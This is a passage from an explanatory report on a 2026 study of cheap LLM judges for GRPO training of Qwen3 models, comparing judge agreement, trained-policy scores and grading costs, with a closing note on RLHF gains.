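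Model judges also cost money, since each sampled answer may need several calls. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) tested how much quality a developer loses by using a cheap judge. They screened 52 models as judges and picked 12 to train Qwen3 models with GRPO on medical, legal and financial tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 then scored the trained policies. These three were too expensive to use during training, so the study can't show how well a policy trained with one of them as judge would have done.

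The judges that agreed most with the three reference models did not always train the best policies. On the full medical test, an 8-billion-parameter policy scored 0.46 when trained with Grok 4.20 as the judge and 0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, a much cheaper open-weight model. It scored only 0.37 with GPT-oss 20B, although that judge agreed with the reference models more often than Grok did. Agreement on individual criteria doesn't account for how much each criterion is weighted, and GRPO uses only the differences in score between answers to the same prompt, so a judge can make many errors that barely affect training.

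Very weak judges did cause harm, and one left the smallest policy well below its untrained score. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, used as a judge, also produced policies worse than no training, although on one of the tests it agreed with the references about as well as Gemma 4 26B did. A quick check of agreement can therefore miss a judge that will make a policy worse.

Across all the tests, policies trained with Gemma 4 26B as the judge scored an average of 1 point out of 100 below those trained with the best judge in each setting. Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, mainly because Gemma's price per token is lower. Plesner and colleagues chose Gemma after seeing the results, which biases the comparison in its favor. A rule that picked the cheapest judge above a set level of accuracy lost 2.7 points on average and 6.2 on the full medical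 test. Even so, the price of judging is no longer a strong reason to choose offline DPO on such tasks, though the cost of generating the answers remains.

Older forms of human feedback may still add something that checks and rubrics miss. Timbers remembers large gains from Nemotron 3 Super's RLHF stage, beyond what the model had learned from earlier rewards. But it's unclear from his recollection whether the gains came from the human preferences or from the extra training. Testing that would require a run of the same length with another reward.
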